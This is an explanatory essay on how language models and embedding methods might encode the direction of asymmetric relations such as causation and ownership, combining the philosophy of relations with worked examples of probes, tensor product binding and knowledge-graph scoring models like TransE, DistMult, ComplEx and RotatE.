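# How neural networks represent asymmetric relations such as causation and ownership

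## What an asymmetric relation is and how a network could hold one

A relation is asymmetric if, whenever it holds from a to b, it does not hold from b to a. For example, if Maria is Tom's parent, then Tom is not Maria's parent. Causation and ownership usually work the same way, so "smoking causes cancer" and "Ann owns the dog" become false when their terms are swapped. A language model, which is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, has to distinguish each claim from its reverse to answer questions about them. The model holds only numbers, and it is not obvious whether those numbers encode the direction of a relation or whether the direction comes from how the model processes them afterwards.

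### Symmetric, non-symmetric and asymmetric relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) classifies two-place relations by whether they still hold when the terms are swapped. A relation R is symmetric if y bears R to x whenever x bears R to y, as with "married to". It is non-symmetric if this fails for some pair, and asymmetric if y never bears R to x when x bears R to y, as with "is the parent of". If Ann loves Ben, he may or may not love her back, so "loves" is non-symmetric but not asymmetric.

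A network needs to record direction for "loves" just as much as for "is the parent of", although it can infer less from "loves". If Maria is the parent of Tom, the network can infer that Tom is not the parent of Maria. If Ann loves Ben, it can't infer whether Ben loves Ann. "Chase" is similar to "loves" because dogs may also chase cats, but "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" still describe different events.

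Philosophers say that a non-symmetric relation can apply to the same things in more than one way. For example, "loves" can apply to Ann and Ben with either one as the lover. The places in a relation (lover and loved, owner and thing owned) are its roles, and the things that occupy them are the fillers. Binding links each filler to the role it occupies.

The converse of a relation R is the same relation stated from the other side, so x bears the converse to y whenever y bears R to x. For example, "is owned by" is the converse of "owns", and "is the child of" is the converse of "is the parent of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this connection as necessary, since neither could hold without the other.

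Because relations have converses, word order can change while the direction of the relation stays the same. "Ann owns the dog" and "the dog is owned by Ann" mention Ann and the dog in opposite orders but report the same fact. "The dog owns Ann" also mentions the dog first but reports a different fact. A network that handles ownership properly has to treat the first two sentences alike and distinguish the third from both, which it cannot do using only the order in which Ann and the dog are mentioned.

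### Causation, ownership and the hard cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes causation as asymmetric, in that if A causes B, then "typically" B does not also cause A. The direction matters largely for practical reasons. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, points out that someone who knows a mechanism can predict how changing the cause will affect the effect, and that changing the effect will do nothing to the cause. For example, a fall in smoking lowers the number of lung cancers, but surgically removing tumours does not lower the number of people who took up smoking.

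Correlations do not show which of two things causes the other. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 smoke, and that 20 of the smokers and 8 of the others have lung cancer. Cancer is then ten times as common among smokers (10% against 1%), but smoking is also more common among people with cancer (20 of 28, or 71%) than among everyone else (180 of 972, or about 19%). In general, "C raises the probability of E" and "E raises the probability of C" are both equivalent to P(C and E) > P(C) × P(E), which stays the same when C and E are swapped. Kalinin similarly notes that when scientists fit regressions and deep networks to measurements, the association is symmetric and the analyst usually decides which variable is the target. A language model has an advantage because its training text includes sentences that explicitly state which way the causation runs, but it still has to preserve that direction.

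Feedback loops complicate the claim that causation is asymmetric, since anxiety causes insomnia and insomnia causes anxiety. The encyclopedia article *Causation* resolves this case by dating the episodes: anxiety on Monday evening causes insomnia on Monday night, which causes anxiety on Tuesday morning, so no episode of insomnia is both cause and effect of the same episode of anxiety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes token causation, which relates particular events, from type causation, which relates kinds of event. In the insomnia example, the loop is between types, and causation between tokens is still asymmetric.

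Kalinin makes the same argument about many physical systems. A thermostat measures the temperature and drives a heater, which changes the temperature. This looks circular only if the description leaves out time. By contrast, *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) holds that models without cycles are insufficient for many applications where causal cycles can arise at equilibrium. Its examples include coupled oscillators, supply, demand and price, gene regulation, and climate feedback. A language model that reads "Anxiety causes insomnia" should not conclude that the reverse is false, because the sentence doesn't specify when either occurs.

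Some lawful relations are symmetric and have a causal direction only when someone acts on them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, with R a constant. Kalinin observes that the law doesn't make either pressure or volume the cause of the other. If an experimenter compresses the gas at a constant temperature, pressure becomes the effect, but another experiment can make volume the effect.

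Ownership is usually asymmetric because people and organisations own things, such as dogs and houses, that cannot own anything. Companies, however, can own shares in each other. In November 2023 Renault Group (2023) announced a 15% cross-shareholding with the Japanese carmaker Nissan, and in March 2025 Renault Group (2025) reported an agreement to lower each side's minimum stake to 10%. "Owns shares in" is therefore non-symmetric rather than asymmetric. Ownership of a particular block of stock is still asymmetric, since Renault owns its Nissan stock and the stock does not own Renault.

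### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer does the same kind of calculation with its own settings. The vector for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total for each token is the residual stream. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of ways networks might store relations, mentions a proposal that treats the residual stream as a communication channel, where layers can add new data and read what earlier layers left.

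Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it can access, collects information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's residual stream. In "Ann owns the dog", a head at "dog" can bring in information about "Ann" and "owns". The model also has information about each token's position in the text.

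In most models that generate text, attention heads can use only the current token and earlier ones. The hidden states at "Ann" are therefore computed without "owns the dog" and contain nothing about the dog. If the model records that Ann owns this dog, the full record must be stored at "dog" or a later token.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In next-token training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text, and a procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A model can hold a fact in its weights if the fact appeared in training, or in its hidden states if the fact appears in the text it is processing, and the direction of a relation can be lost in either place.

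A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "Ann is the owner", from a network's hidden states without changing the network. If the probe succeeds on new examples, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is enough to recover the property.

In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state to see whether the output changes as predicted. If changing the part that seems to encode the owner makes the model name a different owner, that part affects the answer.

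Probes and interventions sometimes give different results. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports in which the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best vector for changing it. They also note that a probe can easily pick up correlations that play no part in the model's computation. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but finding out whether the model relies on it requires an intervention.

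### Why adding word vectors loses direction

The simplest way to store a sentence in a single vector is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose that "cats" is (2, 1), "chase" is (0, 3) and "dogs" is (1, −1). Real vectors are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same:

- "Cats chase dogs" is (2, 1) + (0, 3) + (1, −1) = (3, 3).
- "Dogs chase cats" is (1, −1) + (0, 3) + (2, 1) = (3, 3).

The sentences describe opposite events but have the same vector. Using more numbers per word would not help, because the order of the terms never affects a sum. A better readout would not help either. The readout is whatever turns a hidden state into an answer, and it must give the same answer if it receives (3, 3) in both cases. The sum shows that cats, dogs and chasing are involved, but not which animal is the agent (the one who acts) and which is the patient (the one acted upon).

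This matters because sums are central to how researchers think about networks. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer represents its input as a weighted sum of "feature vectors", one for each property present. Wattenberg and Viégas accept that evidence for the hypothesis is growing and that sums are a good way to represent unordered sets. They illustrate the limitation with a scene containing a duck and a capybara, where the plain sum is the same whichever animal is on top.

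A transformer does not have to represent a sentence as a plain sum of word vectors, because it keeps a separate vector for each token and has information about position. Even within a single vector, it could preserve the direction of a relation by transforming each word's vector according to its role before adding. The example therefore shows only that a plain sum of word vectors cannot carry direction, not that transformers lose it.

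Direction can also disappear when a method compares vectors instead of adding them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning* that standard measures of distance and similarity are symmetric. The distance from "dog" to "animal" equals the distance from "animal" to "dog", although every dog is an animal and many animals are not dogs. Their method passes the source and the target of the relation through different transformations before it scores the pair, so at least part of the direction comes from the scoring, even if the terms' vectors are unchanged.

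### Two views of direction and three meanings of "use"

The intrinsic and use views differ on where direction in a trained network comes from. On the intrinsic view, the internal state encodes direction in a form that stays the same across wordings and questions. For example, "Ann owns the dog" and "the dog is owned by Ann" would both produce a state that marks Ann as the owner in the same way, whatever question follows. On the use view, direction comes from how the state is trained, queried or read out. Evidence about one of these three kinds of use does not settle the others.

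The direction of a relation can mean the order in which its terms appear in the training text. Next-token training on "Ann owns the dog" teaches a model to predict "dog" after "Ann owns the", but not to predict "Ann" from "the dog". The model may then complete the sentence but fail to name the dog's owner, which researchers call the reversal curse.

"Who owns the dog?" and "What does Ann own?" can be about the same fact, with the owner missing from one and the possession from the other. A model might work out who has which role only when it has to answer such a question. This can be tested in models where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A question placed after the text cannot change the hidden states already computed for the text, so any effect it has must arise at later tokens. If the question comes before the text, the text's hidden states may depend on it.

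The remaining meaning is the later computation that reads the state, either in the model's later layers or in an outside probe. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a case where the choice of readout determined the result. The study compares concept vectors, each of which stands for one concept in a model, with a graph of mathematical definitions. Each arrow in the graph leads from a narrower structure to a broader one that covers all its instances, as "rectangle" covers every square. The concept vectors reflected how close two concepts were in the graph, but not which concept included the other or which objects were instances of which structures.

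Yet a probe on the same model's activations could detect whether an object was an instance of a structure, as could a modified concept vector computed from the token where a question named the object. The probe failed when the researchers applied it to word statistics instead of activations, which is some evidence that it detected more than which words tend to occur together.

Someone who examined only the ordinary concept vectors might have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent this asymmetry. Experimenters can also wrongly conclude that a model does represent an asymmetry. A probe that always receives the owner first and the possession second can learn the direction of the relation from that order, so its success is informative only if they have also tested it with the order reversed.

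## The argument over whether direction lies in the representation or in its use

Long before language models existed, philosophers were debating whether relations such as loving and owning have a direction themselves, or whether only sentences about them do. This debate cannot settle how a network stores "Ann owns the dog", but it separates the fact from the ways of stating it, and a network could encode either.

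### Whether relations themselves have a direction

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) that a relation between two terms has a "sense", meaning that it runs from one term to the other. If Ann loves Ben, loving runs from Ann to Ben. Russell thought this notion too basic to define. The view is now called directionalism, and Dixon (2022), in *Directionalism and Relations of Arbitrary Symmetry*, divides it into three claims:

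- Every relation applies to its terms in an order.
- Every relation has a converse, which applies to the same terms in the opposite order.
- A relation that is necessarily symmetric is identical to its converse, and any other relation is distinct from its converse.

Dixon defends directionalism, but notes that philosophers have largely turned away from it since Timothy Williamson criticised it in 1985 and Kit Fine in 2000. Much of the difficulty comes from converse relations. "Ann loves Ben" and "Ben is loved by Ann" appear to describe a single fact, but if "loves" and "is loved by" stand for different relations, it is unclear which one the fact contains. Fine and Williamson both attribute direction to the description rather than to the relation. Fine saw no good reason to choose either one, and concluded that the relation in the fact is neutral, meaning that it has no direction. Williamson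 held that a relation and its converse are the same relation, and that the two verbs follow opposite conventions about where the names go.

Fine's argument depends on the premise that one fact cannot be an instance of two relations. A directionalist could reject this and say that the same fact is an instance of both loving, taken from Ann to Ben, and being loved, taken from Ben to Ann. Another option is Russell's 1903 view that the two sentences express different things that imply each other. By 1913 he had changed his mind and regarded "before" and "after" as two words for one relation with two positions.

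Positionalism holds that a relation has positions, which are much like the roles of owner and thing owned. When Ann loves Ben, Ann fills the lover position and Ben fills the beloved position, and neither position comes first. Symmetric relations are difficult for this account. If "next to" had two positions, Ann and Ben could fill them in two ways, although there is only one way for them to be next to each other. A single position that both people share solves this case, but it fails for three people sitting clockwise around a table. They can sit in two different orders, whereas one shared position would allow only one arrangement and three separate positions would allow six.

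For a given set of terms, a network needs at least as many distinguishable states as there are ways the relation can apply to them. Dixon calculates this number by dividing n!, the number of orders in which n terms can come, by the number of reorderings that always leave the claim equivalent. "Loves" can apply to two people in 2 ÷ 1 = 2 ways and "next to" in 2 ÷ 2 = 1 way. For the three people around the table, moving everyone one seat along makes no difference, so the answer is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. "Gives", with a giver, a recipient and a gift, can apply in 6 ÷ 1 = 6 ways.

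### Fine's substitutions and MacBride's reply

Fine rejected positions as well as directions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, nothing inside the state of Ann's loving Ben distinguishes it from Ben's loving Ann. The two states differ in how each connects to other states through substitution. For example, replacing Ann with Ben and the dog with the car turns "Ann owns the dog" into "Ben owns the car", but it turns "the dog owns Ann" into "the car owns Ben", which is a different state.

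These links pair Ann with Ben and the dog with the car, and further substitutions would sort the participants in every ownership claim into two groups, without identifying which group is the owners. Fine did not need that information to explain how the two states differ, but anyone trying to interpret a network needs it.

Fraser MacBride replied in 2007 that Fine's account fails and that non-symmetric relations are directional after all. One of his objections is that substitution is itself non-symmetric. In "Ann loves Ben", substituting Ann for Ben gives "Ann loves Ann", while substituting Ben for Ann gives "Ben loves Ben". An account of order that relies on substitution therefore seems to assume what it should explain. MacBride also objected that Fine's account cannot explain a relation that holds between only two things. If Antony loved Cleopatra and nobody else loved anyone, there would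 be no other case of loving to compare, but his loving her would still differ from her loving him. Fine answered both objections the same year, and others have since developed his account.

By 2014 MacBride had moved to primitivism. He still accepted that Ann's loving Ben differs from Ben's loving Ann, but denied that anything more basic explains the difference. Dorr takes a more radical position in *Non-symmetric Relations*, arguing that such relations do not exist and could not exist. The dispute remains open partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers have not agreed on which questions about order are genuine.

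Mathematics does not easily settle the argument, because a common definition of an ordered pair depends on a convention for reading it. The definition represents (Ann, dog) by two sets, one containing only Ann and the other containing Ann and the dog. Sets have no order. According to the encyclopedia, the definition works only if everyone assumes that the member of the smaller set comes first. With the opposite convention, the same two sets would represent (dog, Ann).

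### What gives an internal state its content

Russell, Williamson, Fine and MacBride wrote about relations in general, so their arguments do not show how a network works. A network can store an order even if owning has no direction, just as the sentence "Ann owns the dog" does, and it can fail to record a direction if owning has one. The claim that direction belongs to descriptions does not support the view that direction lies in a representation's use, because a hidden state is itself a kind of description.

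Their work still helps make the intrinsic view precise. A network might encode an active sentence and its passive counterpart as two differently ordered descriptions, and only compute that they agree when a question requires it. The intrinsic view is true only if the network encodes the single fact both sentences report.

The argument also depends on why a list of numbers stands for anything, a question philosophers have asked about neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string and find another, but seems to have no way of learning what any of them refers to. In SHRDLU, a program from 1968 that moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands, the programmer had specified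 what "red" and "block" referred to. A language model has vectors in place of symbols and no programmer who assigns them meanings, so the same problem arises.

At least three things could fix the content of a state, and one is its relations to other states. Training places words that occur in similar contexts near each other, so, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, a model's vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols of older programs. Nearness is symmetric, however, so it cannot by itself distinguish the owner from the thing owned. But if a model also links the occupant of one role to paying, selling and lending, and the occupant of the other to being for sale, those links could label the two groups that substitution left unlabelled.

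Coelho Mollo and Millière favour another candidate, causal history. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding" and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it picks out in the world. In their view, some language models have this connection because of their causal history, particularly models trained on people's ratings of their answers. A model can qualify after learning only from text, and learning from images as well does not guarantee that it will. They do not claim that such a model understands anything. Their argument is also not specifically about order, so a model could refer to Ann and to the dog and still confuse which one owns the other.

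The remaining possibility is that the direction comes from how later layers use the state. On this account, the state represents Ann owning the dog if it leads those layers to produce the answer "Ann" when the model is asked who the owner is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call a meaning intrinsic if it does not depend on interpretation by outsiders such as human users. A meaning that is intrinsic in this sense can still depend on how training shaped the state, or on what the model's later layers do with it. The intrinsic view of direction requires only a stable encoding, so someone can hold it while accepting that the encoding gets its content from its history.

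### A state whose sign means nothing by itself

Let A and B be two companies, so that either could own the other. Suppose that a network's hidden state is u = (3, 1) after a text in which A owns B, and −u = (−3, −1) after a text in which B owns A. A readout w = (1, −1) multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A positive score produces the answer "A owns B", and a negative score produces "B owns A":

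- After a text in which A owns B, the score is (1 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 2.
- After a text in which B owns A, the score is (1 × −3) + (−1 × −1) = −2.

If the weights are changed so that the network produces −u wherever it used to produce u, and vice versa, and the readout is replaced with −w = (−1, 1), every answer stays the same. After a text in which A owns B, for example, the score is still (−1 × −3) + (1 × −1) = 2. But the network used to produce (3, 1) when A owned B, and now it produces (3, 1) when B owns A, so someone who saw only the vector could not tell which company was the owner.

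*Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, an online essay, describes how to apply any reversible transformation to a layer's state and undo it when computing the next layer, which leaves the network's overall behaviour unchanged. The sign flip is a simple case that multiplies every number in the state by −1. More generally, if a reversible matrix M turns each state h into Mh, the readout w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw, and the score is still wᵀM⁻¹Mh = wᵀh.

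Such changes are not always so easy to make in a real network. A commenter on the essay points out that activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, often favour particular axes. Flipping the sign of a ReLU's input changes which numbers it sets to zero, so negating the next layer's weights does not restore the original behaviour. The flip is much easier in the residual stream, where layers add vectors and later layers take weighted sums of them. Training also usually starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so it does not favour u over −u for representing A's owning B.

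Defenders of the intrinsic view can accept all this, because they claim that the two kinds of text lead to consistently different states, not that the plus sign means anything. The flip preserves that difference. The states (3, 1) and (−3, −1) are about 6.3 units apart both before and after it. Other reversible transformations can change the distance, but they cannot merge two different states into one. The essay similarly points out that relabelling the inputs and outputs of a function with a finite set of inputs never changes how many inputs share an output. Likewise, if "A owns B" and "B is owned by A" lead to one state and "B owns A" leads to another, no relabelling of the states will change that grouping.

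A probe shows the same thing. One that scored 100% before the flip would score 0% afterwards without retraining, and reversing its weights would restore every correct answer. A probe with no information would score about 50%.

The reply rebuts the claim that direction is only a matter of labelling, but does not establish the intrinsic view. "A owns B" and "B owns A" also differ in which company comes first, so a state that records only that order would be equally unaffected by the flip. The later layers also might not use the difference between the states.

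After the full flip, −u can stand for A's owning B on all three accounts of what fixes content, because it has the connections that u used to have, texts in which A owns B produce it, and the new readout turns it into "A owns B". If only the readout changes, the network answers "B owns A" after a text in which A owns B, and the accounts can differ on where the error occurs. If history fixes content, the state still stands for A's owning B and the error is in the readout. If the readout fixes content, the state now stands for B's owning A, and the error occurred earlier, when the network produced that state from the text.

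### What each view predicts

If the intrinsic view is right, a network should use the same code across wordings. Researchers can test this by training a probe on active sentences such as "A owns B" and "B owns A" and applying it to passive ones. If the network's states encode roles, the probe should identify A as the owner in "B is owned by A". If they encode only the order of mention, the probe should choose B, and its accuracy should fall from near 100% on active sentences to near 0% on passive ones. The use view allows for a shared code, since training on both wordings could produce one, but it gives no reason to expect that code to extend to wordings that training did not connect.

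The intrinsic view also predicts that the states at the end of a text will mark A as the owner before any question arrives. Researchers can test this in a model that reads from left to right by probing those states. If direction comes from how a question queries the state, it should appear only at the tokens of the question or later. The probe has to be simple for this test to mean much, because a powerful one could take the identity and order of the words from the states and work out the owner itself.

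Another test uses converse questions, such as "Which company is the owner?" and "Which company is the subsidiary?", which ask for opposite roles in the same fact. If both draw on one encoding, a probe or an edit developed with owner questions should also work for subsidiary questions, and a model that learns a new fact through one form should be able to answer the other. Under the use view, a model could succeed on the form it practised and fail on its converse. Facts given in a text and facts stored in the weights need separate tests, because a model could pass with one kind and fail with the other.

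Researchers can test whether the model relies on the code by subtracting 2u from the state u, which gives −u, and leaving the readout unchanged. In the example, the score then falls from 2 to −2 and the answer changes from "A owns B" to "B owns A". (If they flipped the readout too, the answer could not change.) A random change of the same size should not reliably have this effect. On the intrinsic view, the edit should reverse the answers to both questions, making B the owner and A the subsidiary. If the model reads the state differently for each question, the edit might reverse only the answer about the owner, and the model would then name B as both the owner and the subsidiary.

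## How vectors and matrices can encode direction

In the example of the two companies, u meant "A owns B" and −u meant "B owns A" only because we defined them that way. Researchers have devised general schemes, most needing only a few lines of arithmetic, that work for any owner and any possession. A network could use these schemes to encode direction, but experiments are needed to find out which of them, if any, a trained language model uses.

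In "Ann owns Rex", let the vector a = (2, 1) represent Ann and b = (3, 4) represent her dog, Rex. Their plain sum, (5, 5), is the same for "Rex owns Ann", so it doesn't show who owns whom. To encode that, a scheme has to treat the owner and the thing owned differently.

### Binding each filler to its role

A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, has a vector for each role as well as for each filler. To bind Ann to the owner role, multiply every number in Ann's vector by every number in the role's vector and write the results in a grid. This grid is the tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler f and a role r. The representation of the whole fact is the sum of its grids:

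T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Suppose that the owner role is (1, 0) and the owned role is (0, 1):

- Ann ⊗ owner has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0).
- Rex ⊗ owned has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4).
- "Ann owns Rex" is their sum, with the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4).

"Rex owns Ann" has the rows (3, 2) and (4, 1), so the two facts have different representations.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. We find the owner by multiplying each row of T by the owner role's vector, (1, 0), number by number, and adding the results. The row (2, 3) gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2 and the row (1, 4) gives 1 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 1, so the result is Ann's vector, (2, 1). The same steps with the other role's vector, (0, 1), give Rex's vector, (3, 4).

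This is easy because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If the owned role were (1, 1) instead, T would have the rows (5, 3) and (5, 4), and reading it with (1, 0) would give (5, 5), a mixture of Ann and Rex. Reading it with (1, −1) would give (5 − 3, 5 − 4) = (2, 1), which is Ann again, because the dot product of (1, −1) with the owner role is 1 and with the owned role is 0. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It can still be fairly accurate when they are not. But if both roles had the same vector, T would contain only the sum of Ann and Rex, and the direction would be lost.

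The scheme works equally well whether the roles are "owner" and "owned" or "mentioned first" and "mentioned second", so finding a tensor product in a network would not be enough to establish the intrinsic view.

Tensor products are also large, since binding fillers of 1,000 numbers to roles of 3 numbers produces 3,000 numbers. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a more compact alternative called additive matrix binding, which represents an ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are two different matrices. For example, A might leave a vector unchanged while B rotates it by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). If Ann is (2, 1) and Rex is (3, 4), then "Ann owns Rex" is (2, 1) + (−4, 3) = (−2, 4), while "Rex owns Ann" is (3, 4) + (−1, 2) = (2, 6).

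Two numbers are too few to recover both Ann and Rex without knowing in advance which vectors are possible. In longer vectors with few features active at once, random choices of A and B allow approximate recovery. Attention layers also transform the information they collect before adding it to the residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas point out this parallel but list several differences.

The two kinds of binding overlap. McCoy and colleagues fit tensor products to the hidden states of real language models, using another matrix to turn the grid into an ordinary vector. When the roles are fixed, this amounts to multiplying each filler by a matrix for its role and adding a constant. A network could instead have an unrelated vector for every combination, such as "Ann as owner" and "Ann as owned". McCoy and colleagues think this is unlikely in language models, partly because it would require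 a separate vector for every word in every position.

### Translation from one term to the other

Tensor products represent a whole fact. Other schemes score each candidate fact and treat high-scoring facts as true. Researchers developed many of these schemes for knowledge graphs, databases of facts in the form (Ann, owns, Rex). The schemes are much simpler than a language model, so researchers can prove exactly which relations they can represent.

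TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats a relation as a step from one term to the other. If Ann owns Rex, then a + r = b, where r is the vector for "owns". In the example, r = b − a = (1, 3). The score is minus the distance between a + r and b, so a perfect match scores 0:

- For "Ann owns Rex", (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4), which is exactly Rex, so the score is 0.
- For "Rex owns Ann", (3, 4) + (1, 3) = (4, 7), which is about 6.3 units from Ann, so the score is −6.3.

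The converse relation is the opposite step. If "is owned by" has the vector −r = (−1, −3), then adding it to Rex's vector gives Ann's.

Symmetric relations are hard to represent by adding a vector r. If Ann is next to Ben, then Ben is next to Ann, so a + r = b and b + r = a must both hold. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r = 0 and a = b, which means that any two people who are next to each other would need the same vector. Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, note that the two directions can also score the same with different vectors for a and b, if r is perpendicular to the difference between them. However, neither direction is then a perfect match unless r is zero, and r must be perpendicular to the difference for every pair the relation might connect.

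TransE has a different problem with ownership, because one person can own many things. If Ann also owns a car, the car's vector must be a + r = (3, 4), the same as Rex's. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Niu, 2024) gives the example of London and Liverpool, whose vectors TransE makes similar because both are cities in Britain.

TransE also can't represent every pattern of direction. With ordinary distances, the squared distance for "Rex owns Ann" minus the squared distance for "Ann owns Rex" equals 4r · (b − a), where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Which direction scores higher therefore depends only on which term lies further along r. This ranks the terms, and a ranking can't contain a loop. It works for "is older than", but not for a pecking order in which one hen pecks a second, the second pecks a third, and the third pecks the first.

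### Scoring a pair with a matrix

A bilinear score places a matrix between the two vectors:

score(Ann owns Rex) = a′Mb

Here M is the matrix for "owns", and a′ is Ann's vector written as a row. The dot product of each row of M with b gives a new vector, and the dot product of that vector with a is the score. RESCAL, a model from 2011, is designed around this bilinear score and puts no restriction on M. Researchers have since looked for bilinear structure inside trained transformers.

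DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, restricts M to a diagonal matrix, in which every number off the main diagonal is zero. Suppose that M has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1):

- For "Ann owns Rex", the score is (2 × 1 × 3) + (1 × −1 × 4) = 6 − 4 = 2.
- For "Rex owns Ann", the score is (3 × 1 × 2) + (4 × −1 × 1) = 6 − 4 = 2.

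The scores are equal because each term multiplies a number from Ann's vector by the corresponding number from Rex's vector, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. This is true for any entity vectors and any numbers on the diagonal.

Now put 1 in the top right corner of M and −1 in the bottom left, so that its rows are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Multiplying M by Rex's vector gives (7, −7), and multiplying that by Ann's gives 14 − 7 = 7. In the other direction, M times Ann's vector is (3, −3), and multiplying that by Rex's gives 9 − 12 = −3. The two new entries have made the score depend on direction:

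| Matrix | Rows of the matrix | Ann first, Rex second | Rex first, Ann second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | (1, 0), (0, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric, not diagonal | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 13 | 13 |
| Not symmetric | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 7 | −3 |
| Transpose of the matrix above | (1, −1), (1, −1) | −3 | 7 |

A matrix can encode direction only if it differs from its transpose, the matrix obtained by exchanging rows and columns. Entries off the diagonal don't guarantee this, as the second row of the table shows. A matrix that equals its transpose is symmetric, and *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) connects DistMult's limitation to the standard linear algebra result that rotating the axes can make a real matrix diagonal only if the matrix is symmetric.

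The transpose also represents the converse relation, since b′Mᵀa equals a′Mb. If M is the matrix for "owns", then Mᵀ can represent "is owned by", and "Rex is owned by Ann" scores 7, the same as "Ann owns Rex".

These models usually convert a score to a probability with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). With the non-symmetric matrix, the score of 7 for "Ann owns Rex" becomes 99.9%, and the score of −3 for "Rex owns Ann" becomes about 5%. The diagonal matrix gives both claims a probability of 88%.

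Any M is the sum of a symmetric part, which contributes equally to both directions, and an antisymmetric part, whose contribution changes sign when the terms are swapped. In the example they contribute 2 and ±5, which gives 2 + 5 = 7 one way and 2 − 5 = −3 the other. Ownership needs both parts, because with only the antisymmetric part, one direction would score above zero for every pair unless both scored exactly zero. This suits "is older than", but in most pairs of a person and a dog, neither owns the other. For Ann and a neighbour's dog, a symmetric contribution of −8 combined with the same ±5 would give scores of −3 and −13, so neither direction would count as ownership.

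### Complex numbers and rotations

If each entity has 100 numbers, the unrestricted matrix M has 10,000 for every relation, compared with 100 for DistMult. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) showed in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* that a model can represent direction without such a large matrix. Their model, ComplEx, keeps DistMult's simple multiplication but uses complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i² = −1.

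A pair of ordinary numbers can be written as one complex number, so Ann becomes 2 + i and Rex becomes 3 + 4i. Before multiplying, ComplEx replaces the second term with its conjugate, which reverses the sign of the part with i. The score is the real part of the product, the part without i:

score = Re(w × first term × conjugate of second term)

For "Ann owns Rex", (2 + i)(3 − 4i) = 10 − 5i. For "Rex owns Ann", (3 + 4i)(2 − i) = 10 + 5i. Swapping the terms has changed only the sign in front of 5i, and the relation's number w determines whether that sign affects the score:

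- If w = 1, both directions score 10, as a symmetric relation requires.
- If w = i, "Ann owns Rex" scores 5 and "Rex owns Ann" scores −5.
- If w = 0.2 + i, the scores are 7 and −3, the same as with the non-symmetric matrix.

The real part of w thus corresponds to the symmetric part of M, and the imaginary part to the antisymmetric part. Replacing w with its conjugate gives the converse relation. *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (2017) similarly treats ComplEx as closely related to the bilinear models. In this example, w = p + qi gives the same scores as a matrix with the rows (p, q) and (−q, p).

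RotatE (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also uses complex numbers, but it goes back to moving from one term to the other, with a rotation instead of a step. Each number in the relation's vector has size 1, so multiplying a point by it turns the point around the origin without changing how far away it is. Ann, at 2 + i, is closer to the origin than Rex, at 3 + 4i, so no rotation can take one exactly to the other. Training would have to move them, so suppose that Rex is at −1 + 2i.

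"Owns" can then be a quarter turn, which is multiplication by i. Applying it to Ann gives (2 + i) × i = −1 + 2i, which is Rex. Applying it to Rex gives −2 − i, which is on the opposite side of the origin from Ann and about 4.5 units from her. A quarter turn the other way, multiplication by −i, leads from Rex back to Ann and represents "is owned by".

A half turn solves the problem that TransE has with symmetric relations. If Ben's vector is the negative of Ann's, a half turn takes each to the other, and the two vectors stay distinct. Sun and colleagues show that a relation in RotatE is symmetric only if every number in its vector is 1 or −1. Rotations can also form loops, since three turns of 120 degrees return to the starting point.

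### What the scoring models learn

A model that can represent direction may still fail to learn it. Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues generated relations among 50 entities and trained each model on 80% of the facts about one relation. When the relation was random apart from being antisymmetric, only ComplEx and RESCAL learned the pattern. DistMult failed, as expected, because its score is symmetric. TransE also did badly, which surprised the researchers because its score is not symmetric.

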